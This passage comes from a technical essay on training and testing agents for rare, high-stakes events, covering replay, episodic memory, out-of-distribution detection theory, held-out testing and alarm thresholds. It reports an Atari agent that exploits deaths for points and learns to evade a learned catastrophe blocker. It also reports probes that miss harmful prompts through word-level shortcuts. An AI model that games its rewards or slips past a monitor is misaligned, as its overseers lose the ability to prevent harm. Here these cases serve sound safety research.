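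All these schemes require developers to know which cases are rare. Chan and colleagues argue that a general solution shouldn't depend on that knowledge, because the skew may be hard to identify in practice. For example, a developer could balance the number of pedestrians and cars in the training data and still have almost no examples of children half hidden behind vans.

### Replaying surprising experience

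Prioritised replay avoids the need for a list of rare cases. The agent stores its experiences and trains on them again, choosing those with large prediction errors more often. The error is

δ = reward + γ · estimated value of the next state − estimated value of the current state

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The chance of replaying an experience is proportional to |δ| raised to some power. With a power of 0.5, an experience with 100 times the error comes up 10 times as often.

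Chan and colleagues tested this in the Playroom's putting task, using R2D2, an agent that learns from stored experience. Prioritised replay raised its score on rare objects from 0.36 to 0.44 and its score on all objects from 0.51 to 0.61, so the method seems to have improved learning in general without narrowing the gap between the two scores. Using a higher power, which favours surprising experiences more strongly, made little difference.

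An agent can replay only the experiences it still has stored. If it keeps its last million steps and an event occurs once in 10 million steps, it will have no stored example about 90% of the time. Large errors can also come from noise, or from experiences that wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, which is why Mattar and Daw's formula uses gain instead of surprise.

Replay also helps little if the agent has never found a good response. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training for rare high-reward attempts instead of the average reward. In a text-based maze, 16 attempts at a time were enough for such successes to appear regularly in training. With methods that maximised the average reward, attempts became less varied within the first few hundred steps and changed little afterwards. The paper deals with rare successes, not rare situations, but an agent in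 an unfamiliar emergency may face both.

### A separate memory for rare episodes

Changes to a network's parameters can't overwrite an episode stored outside the network. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) describes an IMPALA agent with such a store and a way to choose what to put in it.

The agent's recent states first go into a temporary buffer. The network learns to match each image with an altered copy of itself, made by adding noise and blacking out a rectangle. It usually finds this harder for unfamiliar images, so the method tracks a running average of each image's matching error:

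new average = β · old average + (1 − β) · latest error

The agent treats states whose averages stay high as rare. At regular intervals, it moves the rarest ones to the long-term store, along with the network's internal state at the time. When the agent later meets a similar situation, it retrieves the closest matches and feeds a weighted average of the internal states saved with them back into the network.

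The researchers tested this on smaller versions of the Gridworld and Labyrinth and on a new 3D world. These are the Gridworld results:

| Agent | Training mix | All cases equally often | Rarest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 88.3% | 41.1% | 0.0% |
| With memory | 92.9% | 51.2% | 25.0% |
| With memory and image matching | 94.8% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Full method, storing the rarest states | 98.5% | 66.3% | 25.2% |

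Nearly all the improvement on the rarest cases came from having a memory, and choosing rare states to store in it added only 0.1 percentage points. That choice helped much more with moderately rare cases, which explains the rise from 52.3% to 66.3% when all cases came up equally often.

The rare score is also less informative than it looks, because it covers only four combinations of map and object. This Gridworld had 10 maps with 10 objects each, and the score uses the rarest fifth of both. The agent and the objects always start in the same places, so a score of 25% probably means that the agent had learned one route out of four. In tests of different settings, the score was always close to 0, 25% or 50%. Moving 32 states at a time into the store instead of 16 lowered it from 49.8% to 0.

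In the new 3D world, storing the rarest states raised the rare score from 43.0% to 55.6%, but that test seems to cover at most two combinations. The gain was smaller in the Labyrinth, from 27.5% to 32.2% on 6 of the original 30 tasks. Fernandes and colleagues could not reproduce Chan's results on the full Gridworld with their own version of IMPALA, so scores from the two studies aren't comparable.

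Agents built on language models can store experience as text. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), these records help agents keep rare error cases and specialised rules of thumb, and reuse them in similar cases. For example, a note that a certain command once deleted a customer's files can still help after a year without similar cases, provided the agent retrieves it at the right moment.

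### Memory that changes at run time

A system can also update its memory while it is in use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a design from Google Research in which the memory is itself a neural network. It learns to recall one piece of information from another, such as a closed lane from a pattern of flashing lights. Surprise is the gradient of its recall error, which gives the direction and size of the correction its parameters need. At each step t,

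S(t) = η · S(t−1) − θ · gradient(t)

M(t) = M(t−1) + S(t)

Here M stands for the memory's parameters, η sets how much earlier surprise carries over, and θ sets how strongly the new surprise counts. The system learns to adjust η and θ based on the input, and a separate mechanism makes old memories decay. If η stays at 0.9, about 35% of a surprise remains after ten steps.

Behrouz and colleagues included the carry-over because important information may follow a surprising moment without being surprising itself. The formula only partly addresses this, because the carried-over term repeats the correction for the original surprise, while what a later input adds still depends on its own gradient and on θ.

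"Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time" reports that its memory design outperformed standard Transformers and recent recurrent networks on language, reasoning, genomics and time-series tasks. The design also handled inputs of more than 2 million tokens (words or word fragments). These tests don't show whether the memory would help an agent respond to rare hazards.

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version of Titans because Google had not released the code. The memory helped somewhat, raising a ranking score in a film-recommendation task from 0.34 to 0.44, just below an established system's 0.45. But when they froze the rest of the network and updated only the memory on news text, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 rounds, then slowly fell. They suggest that the frozen parts may not have been able to use what the changing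 memory had learned.

Surprise may also be a poor guide to what to keep. *On Memory* (2025) tested Titans-style memory in models that predict the next frame of a video, and found that it did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality. One reason the paper gives is that recent frames usually matter most for the next one, whether or not they were surprising. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), a correction to an earlier paper on a related method, found that surprise depended on an input's position because the memory needs time to warm up, so a car with such a memory might store the first ordinary street of every trip.

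Newer designs differ in how they protect what they store. *Mela* (2026) still uses the gradient to measure surprise, and learns how much past surprise to carry over. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) writes new concepts to a separate store, because a memory network that keeps changing can forget old concepts it no longer rehearses. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies Titans to offline reinforcement learning and uses a learned gate to control how strongly each input enters the memory. In principle, the gate could learn to store what affects the reward and ignore harmless surprises.

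### Forgetting rare scenes during fine-tuning

Many developers now start with a general vision-language model and fine-tune it (train it further) on driving data. The general model may already recognise geese or a boat on a trailer, but fine-tuning can make it worse at noticing them. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 1,000 unusual scenes.

To find these scenes, they listed the elements in about 200,000 images and gave each element e a rarity score:

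r(e) = log[(N + α) / (n + α)]

N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that keeps the score finite. Ignoring α, an element that appears in 20 of 200,000 images scores 9.2, while an element that appears in 180,000 of them scores 0.1. An image's score is the sum of its elements' scores, reduced for images with long lists of objects. People then chose the final 1,000 images from about 2,500 with high scores. Like other rarity scores, this one doesn't measure importance.

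The researchers asked each model to name the noteworthy objects in each scene. A language model gave 1 point for an object that the answer clearly identified, half a point for a vague mention and nothing for an omission. RecogDrive-8B, a driving model fine-tuned on 13 datasets, scored 41.3 out of 100, about three quarters of the 55.2 scored by the general model it came from. Several models fine-tuned on a single dataset kept much less of their original scores, in one case 31.5%.

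RecogDrive's score on traffic questions rose from 42.4 to 45.5, so a developer who checked only those questions would have seen an improvement. The way of fine-tuning also mattered, as tests on one small model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, show:

| Training | Noteworthy objects | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 28.7 |
| All parameters | 23.6 | 35.4 |
| Small added modules (LoRA) | 23.8 | 22.3 |
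| Mao and colleagues' adapter | 29.0 | 41.0 |

LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, but it lost almost as much as full fine-tuning did. The researchers' adapter also leaves the original model unchanged, and it selects learned prompts to suit the question and specialised modules to suit the scene. It had the best score on traffic questions but still lost a fifth of the original score on noteworthy objects. Leaving the original parameters unchanged doesn't prevent forgetting if the added parts change how the model uses them.

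The score depends on what a model mentions, so some of the drop could come from a change in how the models answer rather than in what they can recognise. The study didn't test whether the models drove worse in these scenes. Judges from other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

Builders who give rare cases more weight should check whether the agent gets worse at common ones. Even a small decline can add many failures and be hard to detect. If the failure rate in common situations rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, the agent will fail 100 more times in every 100,000 of them. With separate samples for the old and new versions, builders would need about 44,000 common situations per version for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Running both versions on the same situations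 usually takes fewer.

Training on rare events doesn't always lower scores on common ones. Fernandes and colleagues' full method raised scores on both the training mix and rare cases. Mao and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which scores rose on driving questions but fell on rare objects. Builders therefore need to track common and rare cases separately after every round of training.

An agent may also memorise its rare examples without learning anything that helps with variants of them. The original Gridworld can't reveal this, because an agent can succeed there by memorising a fixed sequence of moves for each map and object. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) changed the task to test for it. In each maze, agents learned to reach 15 of the 20 objects and passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. When those five became the goals, the agents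 did much worse than on the 15 they had trained to reach.

Giving the agents a relevant earlier episode from the same maze helped, but their scores remained far below those for the trained objects. Each agent received a useful episode by design, so an agent that had to search its own memory would probably do worse. Agents also have to learn how to use what they retrieve. In a text task that required reversing known facts, a model given the right documents scored only about 12% if its training contained no examples of a fact and its reversal together.

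Builders can run a similar test by changing one detail of a rare event at a time. If a car has learned to slow down for a child behind a white van, it should also slow down when the van is blue or the child is at the other end of the van. All clips of the same event should go into the same set, either training or test, because an agent that has memorised one frame will also do well on the next.

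## Testing whether an importance estimator works on new kinds of event

Changing the colour of a van tests whether an agent has properly learned a danger that its builders already know about. Builders also want their importance estimator to recognise dangers that are missing from its training data. Suppose they train one on recordings of drivers cutting in, pedestrians stepping out and loads falling off trucks, along with many harmless moments, and label each recording with its avoidable loss. The estimator should then give a high score to the fleet's first flood and a low score to the confetti from its first street carnival, which is just as new but harmless.

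The usual way of testing a learned model can't show whether an importance estimator will work on new kinds of event. Developers train the estimator on a random four-fifths of their labelled events and measure its accuracy on the rest. Both parts contain the same kinds of event in about the same proportions, so high accuracy shows only that the estimator works on new examples of the kinds it was trained on.

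### Why the training data may not settle the answer

From these recordings, an estimator could learn to give a high score when something solid lies in the car's path, or when continuing would hurt someone or damage the car. Both rules give high scores to every cut-in, pedestrian and fallen load, but only the second gives a high score to flood water. More recordings of the same three dangers won't make the estimator more likely to learn the right rule. Its score for a flood will depend on the design of the network, its random starting values and anything it learned before.

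A system that flags everything unfamiliar for a person to assess doesn't have to estimate importance, but it must still learn to recognise what is unfamiliar. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that this learning has limits. In the paper's setting, a detector trains only on familiar examples, then must classify familiar inputs correctly and mark all others as new. The task counts as learnable if some training method approaches the performance of the best detector in a given family as the number of familiar examples grows. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every combination of familiar and new data under consideration.

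Let α be the share of inputs that are new, which nobody knows in advance, and let R_in and R_out be the detector's error rates on familiar and new inputs. Fang and colleagues show that the task is learnable only if, for every α,

lowest value of [(1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out] = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

In other words, a single detector must be able to do as well on both groups as two detectors that each specialise in one.

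This fails when familiar and new inputs can look the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dark, shiny patch of road appears in 20% of familiar scenes, where it is wet tarmac, and in 60% of new scenes, where it is deep water. The sensors can't distinguish the two, but all other scenes are easy to sort. A detector that labels everything familiar makes no errors on familiar scenes, and one that labels everything new makes none on new scenes, so the right-hand side is zero. But if a quarter of all scenes are new, any detector will get at least 15% of scenes wrong, however it labels the shiny patches. It should label them familiar if fewer than a quarter of scenes are new, and new if more are. The training data contain no new scenes, so they can't be used to work out which label is better.

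Fang and colleagues prove that no method can learn the task if such an overlap can occur and the family of detectors can reach zero error on each group separately. They also prove that if new data may come from anywhere, the task is unlearnable for any family that can divide inputs into familiar and new in more than one way.

Ruling out overlap doesn't always help. The task remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

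- For every input, at least one detector in the family marks it as new.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of points it can divide in every possible way.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a detector in the family can accept as familiar.

For example, straight lines on a sheet of paper can divide the three corners of a triangle into two groups in every possible way, but they can't do this for four points. If familiar inputs are at two opposite corners of a square and new ones are at the other two, no straight line separates the groups, even though they don't overlap.

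For detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks, the task without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, since there are about 10^9,864 possible grey images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades. But even in the simplest case, with one familiar class, the task is learnable only if the family of detectors contains almost every way of dividing those images into familiar and new, and no practical network comes close to providing that many.

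The theory also identifies cases in which detection can be learned. If new inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, a detector can, under fairly mild further conditions, learn to find them by measuring the distance to the nearest familiar example. That might cover an elephant on a motorway, but not deep water that looks like a wet road. Detection is also learnable if the possible familiar distributions are finite in number, the inputs are bounded, and one detector in the family is close to the best on familiar data and on every kind of new data considered. Builders would have to restrict the range of new events in advance to know that this last condition holds.

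The difficulty remains even if a method only ranks inputs by how new they seem, without setting a threshold. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which scores such rankings, and conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere. Li and colleagues add that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers do not fix standard detectors, because the detectors measure uncertainty or distance rather than whether an input came from a different distribution.

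Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, and show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability. Under this standard, roughly, the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, so a builder may know that enough data would work without knowing how much that is.

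All these theorems are about recognising new inputs. They rule out a detector that works for every kind of new data, but not one that works for the new events a car is likely to meet. But even a perfect detector of new events would flag harmless ones, like the confetti, along with important ones, like the flood.

### Why it may work anyway

Most new events consist largely of familiar parts. Suppose a road scene has one of 5 obstacles, one of 4 road types and one of 3 kinds of weather. These 12 parts make 60 combinations. If each part multiplies the avoidable loss by a fixed factor, an estimator can learn the factors from about a dozen well-chosen combinations and then score the rest correctly. A piano on an icy bridge would get a high score even if the training data contained pianos only on dry streets and ice only on empty bridges.

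The approach fails when parts interact, as when a parked van hides a child. The estimator has to learn from other examples that one object can hide another. If it has learned this from pedestrians behind buses, it may generalize to children behind vans.

General models offer another reason for hope, because an event missing from the driving data may still appear in their general training data. Language models are trained on text about floods, black ice and gas leaks, and about what happens to people who drive into them. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, separated dangerous from harmless anomalies fairly well in Sinha and colleagues' air-taxi scenes. But there was probably little text about queues of robotaxis after a fireworks show before July 2026. Mao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models on driving data weakened their general knowledge, so further training on known dangers may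 do the same.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well an estimator works on material from new sources. Their estimators were meant to detect conversations in which a language model's output could do substantial harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a larger model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

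Their preferred design, the attention probe, gives each word or word fragment a weight and a score for how strongly it suggests high stakes. The probe's overall score depends on the weighted average of these scores. Since the larger model has already computed the activations, the probe needs about a million times less computation than a separate language model that reads the conversation.

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes only on text that GPT-4o wrote. At first its high-stakes examples relied too heavily on certain words, so they had it generate situations first and then write messages in various tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily. They then tested the probes on six other datasets.

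| Test set | What is at stake | Test examples | Separate part available during development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Harm to others | 2,984 | Yes |
| ToolACE | Various | 734 | Yes |
| MT Samples | Medical | 604 | Yes |
| MTS Dialog | Medical | 86 | Yes |
| Mental Health | Harm to others, political | 540 | No |
| Aya Redteaming | Various | 1,513 | No |

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, so they usually scored a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes could serve as a first filter but not as the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users.

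The large language models that ranked conversations best had no training on the task and were only asked to judge the stakes, which supports the argument from general knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the synthetic text, however, the results varied substantially with the random seed, and Gemma-3-12B generalized less well to the new datasets than Llama-3.1-8B. One would expect this if the training examples leave open what the model should do with unfamiliar text, although McKenzie and colleagues suggest that poorly tuned training settings may explain Gemma's weakness.

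The probes improved after training on as few as 32 examples from the target setting, half of them high-stakes, and with more examples they overtook the best prompted model. This shows how quickly an estimator can adapt once somebody has found and labelled examples of a new kind, but not how it performs on the first encounter. If a developer comes across two high-stakes conversations of a new kind each month, finding 16, half of a 32-example set, will take eight months.

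The test was probably easier than real use. Half of its conversations were high-stakes, far more than in most deployments, so a smaller share of alarms would be real in those deployments. The researchers also removed conversations that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10 for stakes or was unsure about. If a fifth of high-stakes conversations in real use were ambiguous, and the probe caught only 10% of those, it would catch 36% of all high-stakes conversations instead of 43%. Ambiguous low-stakes conversations would also add false alarms.

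GPT-4o both wrote the training text and labelled the test sets, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's standard for high stakes, including its mistakes. People who labelled some of the same conversations largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels, sometimes more than with one another's. This agreement makes gross errors unlikely, but people and GPT-4o may still share blind spots.

The test also may not have contained new kinds of danger. The training text covered many domains, and the test sets may have differed from it more in style and source than in what could go wrong. The researchers used the development parts of four test sets to choose the attention probe, so only Mental Health and Aya Redteaming were entirely unseen. High stakes also differ from avoidable loss, since a question about a drug dose is high-stakes even if the model would have answered it correctly without intervention.

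About 100 hand-written challenges show that the probe had learned to rely on particular words instead of the intended concept. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". In another example, the word "jammer" suggested high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and scored the message as low-stakes. An estimator that relies on such words will work on new dangers only if people describe them with the words it has learned.

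### Cyclones stronger than any in training

A weather model allows a cleaner test because researchers can remove one kind of event from its training data and keep the rest. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the state of the atmosphere six hours at a time. A "gray swan" here is a weather event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data.

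The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. From records for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones and a quarter of the data. They then tested a model trained on the remaining data on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. For comparison, they trained other versions with different gaps in the training data.

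| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with all strong storms kept | About the same |
| All Category 3–5 tropical cyclones | Much too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Much better there than with all strong cyclones removed, and as good as the full model for 3 of 13 storms |
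| Category 3–5 cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Much better there than with all strong cyclones removed |

The second row shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The model had learned a lot about Category 1 and 2 storms, but this did not extend to stronger ones. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, the model predicted that it would weaken, which brought the pressure back towards values in the training data. Statisticians who extrapolate from mild events to extreme ones assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, but FourCastNet was trained without such an assumption.

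The model had already seen low pressures in training, because the researchers left in storms from outside the tropics, which often reach them. But those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water, so the relation between wind and pressure differs. Seeing low pressures in the other storms therefore did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. It could, however, use strong tropical cyclones in one ocean to forecast those in another, because they share a mechanism.

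This suggests, though only by analogy, that a car's experience of deep water in Houston may help an estimator in San Antonio, while experience of puddles may not. Sun and colleagues tested only one model design on one type of event, and they expect that some other extremes may be learnable from weaker examples. FourCastNet forecasts weather and doesn't score importance, but people use such forecasts to decide whether to evacuate. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the model trained without strong storms predicted a Category 3 cyclone instead of a Category 5.

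Nothing in the output indicated that this forecast was wrong. All five versions were similarly accurate for global weather, and the version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on weak cyclones and storm tracks. The researchers also checked whether the winds and pressures in the forecasts balanced each other as physics requires. Near the centre of a storm they did not, but the full model was hardly better than the one that failed, so this check would not have shown which model to trust.

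Newer weather models are more accurate, but few comparisons test whether they can extrapolate beyond their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two that it classes as operational had a larger advantage over a leading physics-based system near cyclones than across the world as a whole. This is evidence about extrapolation only to the extent that the test storms were stronger than those in training. Record-breaking events come closer to meeting that condition, and Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), found that physics-based models forecast them better than AI models do.

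### Learned catastrophe detectors

Researchers had met similar problems earlier in simple games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn Atari games without ever causing what they defined as a catastrophe. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A small image classifier, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

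In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle into a forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe, even when the researchers attached it to agents of a different design or to one they had previously rewarded for entering the zone. These tests used agents that were new to the Blocker but kept the same kind of catastrophe.

In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. An agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right corner and wait there for its pursuer. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no Blocker.

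Labelling mistakes, as well as novelty, may have contributed to the Blocker's failures. The researchers found mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting them. Deaths then fell from 2 per 1,000 frames with the original Blocker to 1 per 10,000 with the retrained one. Without any Blocker, the rate was 5 per 1,000. If an estimator misses a new kind of event, its builders should check its training labels before concluding that it can't generalise.

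The Road Runner agent also shows why one test before deployment isn't enough. Suppose an estimator wrongly passes one situation in a million. That may be acceptable if the agent never changes, but an agent that keeps learning will seek the situation out if it brings more reward, and the situation can become routine. Builders therefore need to repeat the test whenever the agent has changed.

Collecting enough examples of catastrophes for such training can take a long time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human work as

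time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Starting with such an agent would have raised the time to 110 days.

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors in layouts the agent had never seen. In one task, the agent crossed a 25-square grid to reach a goal without stepping on lava. A standard agent still walked into lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others. A classifier that blocked dangerous moves reduced these accidents, and so did averaging nine separately trained agents. However, with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often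 than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

In the second task, a platform game called CoinRun, combining five agents hardly reduced accidents. Disagreement among the five still helped to predict accidents, mainly when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the accident was one step away. Predictions ten steps ahead were much worse. In this game the agent often jumps and lands in lava a few steps later, and it can't change course in the air. So disagreement predicted accidents best when the avoidable loss was often already zero. A test of an importance estimator should count an event as caught only if the alarm comes while a better action is still available.

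Lava was the only danger in both tasks during training and testing. Kenton and colleagues say they were asking whether an agent can avoid dangers it has already met, so their results concern new places rather than new kinds of event.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned supervisor that decides when to interrupt a robot in training, what correction to make and when to return control. Unlike the Road Runner Blocker, the supervisor can adjust as the robot's behaviour changes, because it keeps learning alongside the robot. It still can't learn from a new kind of failure until it has encountered one, and the design keeps a human who can take over.

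### Holding out whole causes

Sun and colleagues' method can be applied to any estimator whose builders have the resources to retrain it. The method is to remove one cause of loss from the training data, train the estimator from scratch, and test it on the removed events, then put those events back and repeat with another cause. These made-up results for 1,000 important events show how much this test can change how well an estimator appears to work.

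| Cause | Events | Caught after a random split | Caught when the cause was absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles cutting in | 400 | 97% | 90% |
| Pedestrians stepping out | 300 | 96% | 85% |
| Fallen loads | 200 | 95% | 70% |
| Floods | 100 | 95% | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 96% | 77% |

The random split puts about 80 floods into training and 20 into the test, so the estimator only has to recognise a kind of event it has already seen. When all 100 floods are left out of training, it misses 88 of them. This is hard to see from the average of 77%, because floods are the smallest group. Floods account for 38% of the misses, and if each missed flood causes ten times the loss of any other miss, they account for 86% of the total loss. Builders should report misses separately for each cause.

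A good average score can hide poor performance on one kind of event. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did, but did poorly on storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. People in the path of such a storm would have cared more about the model's accuracy on sudden turns than about its average accuracy.

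Builders should define a cause by what makes carrying on harmful, not by how the event looks. A flooded underpass and a flooded creek crossing have the same cause, so leaving either in the training data makes the test too easy. To test whether an estimator works on more severe events than it was trained on, builders can instead remove only the severe ones, for example by keeping puddles and removing water deeper than 20 centimetres. They should also train a version with the same number of events removed at random, as Sun and colleagues did, to check that any drop in performance isn't due to the smaller dataset.

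Builders should also hold out some harmless kinds of event. An estimator that gave a high score to everything new would catch every flood, fallen load and pedestrian in the test above, but it would also flag the confetti. The number of false alarms a fleet can accept depends on base rates, but builders can't work it out without measuring the false-positive rate on new harmless events. They also need to fix the threshold before they see the held-out events, since a threshold chosen afterwards will make the estimator look better than it is.

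Retraining a large model takes a lot of computing. Sun and colleagues trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, five for each version of the data, and each copy took about seven days on four graphics cards. That is 700 card-days for a model they chose partly because it needs relatively little computing to train. A probe needs far less, but removing floods from its training set doesn't remove what the underlying language model learned about floods from books and news. The test then measures how well the estimator handles dangers that people have written about. To test it on dangers that nobody has described, builders need events that first happened after the language model's training ended.

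### Finding test events by another route

Held-out events give a misleading result if the estimator helped to find them. If builders assemble a test set from the clips their estimator scored highest, the estimator will seem to catch nearly everything, because the events it missed never entered the test. Test events should come from accident reports, complaints, insurance claims, or people reviewing randomly chosen recordings.

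An independent list also makes it possible to estimate the total number of important events. Suppose the estimator found 90 important events in a month of driving, and accident reports and complaints list 40, including 30 that the estimator found. The estimator therefore found about 75% of the events on the independent list. If it found the same share of all important events, there were about 90 / 0.75 = 120, and 20 of them appear on neither list. This assumes that events on the independent list are no easier for the estimator to find than other events. If the most obvious events are more likely to appear on both lists, the true total is above 120 and the estimator found less than 75% of them.

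When real events are too scarce, builders can simulate more. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start with a real hurricane and use a weather model to find small changes in the initial conditions that would have led to a much worse outcome. Their main example is Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered simulation, Fiona turns west and strikes the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with a pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They got similar results with four other hurricanes.

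Such storms would be useful for emergency planning, but they are a weaker test of AI weather models. The method can produce only storms that its own weather model can represent. If AI models share a weakness, as the failure on Category 5 storms suggests they might, storms made with one model may not reveal it in another. Physics-based simulations are a more independent source. Sun and colleagues suggest using them to generate rare storms for training, and according to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Sun proposes linking the two types of model in a feedback loop. Builders who do this should keep some simulated storms out of the loop for testing.

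### How many events a claim needs

Suppose an estimator catches all 20 events in a held-out test. With so few events, it is better to use the exact formula behind the 3/n rule. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, with 95% confidence, so the estimator could still miss about one in seven such events.

| To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below | Events needed if it misses none | Events needed if it misses one |
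|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Repeated runs on the same event don't count as separate events. Sun and colleagues made 5,100 forecasts with each version of the model, but these came from 20 storms, five copies of the model and 51 slightly different starting points. The forecasts reliably show how the model handles those 20 storms, but the sample size is 20 for a claim about Category 5 cyclones in general and one for a claim about unseen kinds of weather.

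The same applies to a fleet. If the estimator caught 20 events, made up of five floods, five rockfalls, five gas leaks and five fallen power lines, the builders have tested four causes. Even if these four are a random sample of the causes still to come, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that the estimator will miss entirely is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Testing 50 more floods would narrow the estimate for floods but leave this limit unchanged.

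To bring the limit for new causes down to 5%, the builders would need to test the estimator on 59 different causes and find that it missed none. If a fleet encounters ten new causes of serious loss each year, collecting 59 would take about six years. By then the builders would probably have retrained the estimator many times, and each new version would need its own test on causes that were not used in its training.

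## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the response

Builders have to decide how high an importance estimator's score must be before the agent acts on it. The right threshold depends on how much loss a response would cause and how much it can prevent.

### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, L the avoidable loss if it is real (leaving out the cost of the response), and C the cost of responding. An agent that responds pays C for certain. An agent that carries on suffers the extra loss L with probability p, or p · L on average. Responding is therefore better when

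p · L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

Suppose that pulling over costs $20, mostly in delay, and prevents a loss of $2 million if the hazard is real. The car should pull over whenever the probability that the hazard is real is above 1 in 100,000. A car that waited until the hazard was more likely than not would be using a threshold 50,000 times too high.

Developers rarely have enough data to check a classifier's probabilities at that level. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 1% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 1% turn out to be real. If it gives 1,000 cases a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, they will almost certainly include no real hazard, but that would also happen 37% of the time if the true probability were 1 in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, developers would need about 300,000 such cases without a real hazard to show that the true probability is no higher than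 1 in 100,000. McKenzie and colleagues found their high-stakes probes imperfectly calibrated even on test sets where half the cases were high-stakes, so they used the order of the scores to decide which cases needed a second look.

Builders can likewise treat the score as a ranking, set a threshold, and measure how often the alarms above it are real.

### False alarms at a low base rate

The best of those probes caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a setting where one case in 10,000 matters, a million cases would include 100 that matter. A detector with the same rates would catch 43 of them, miss 57 and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 230 would be real.

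Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of the response. The table gives the net saving over the million cases, assuming each real hazard would cause a $2 million loss and a response always prevents it.

| Cost of one response | Respond to every alarm | Respond in every case |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $85.8 million | $180 million |
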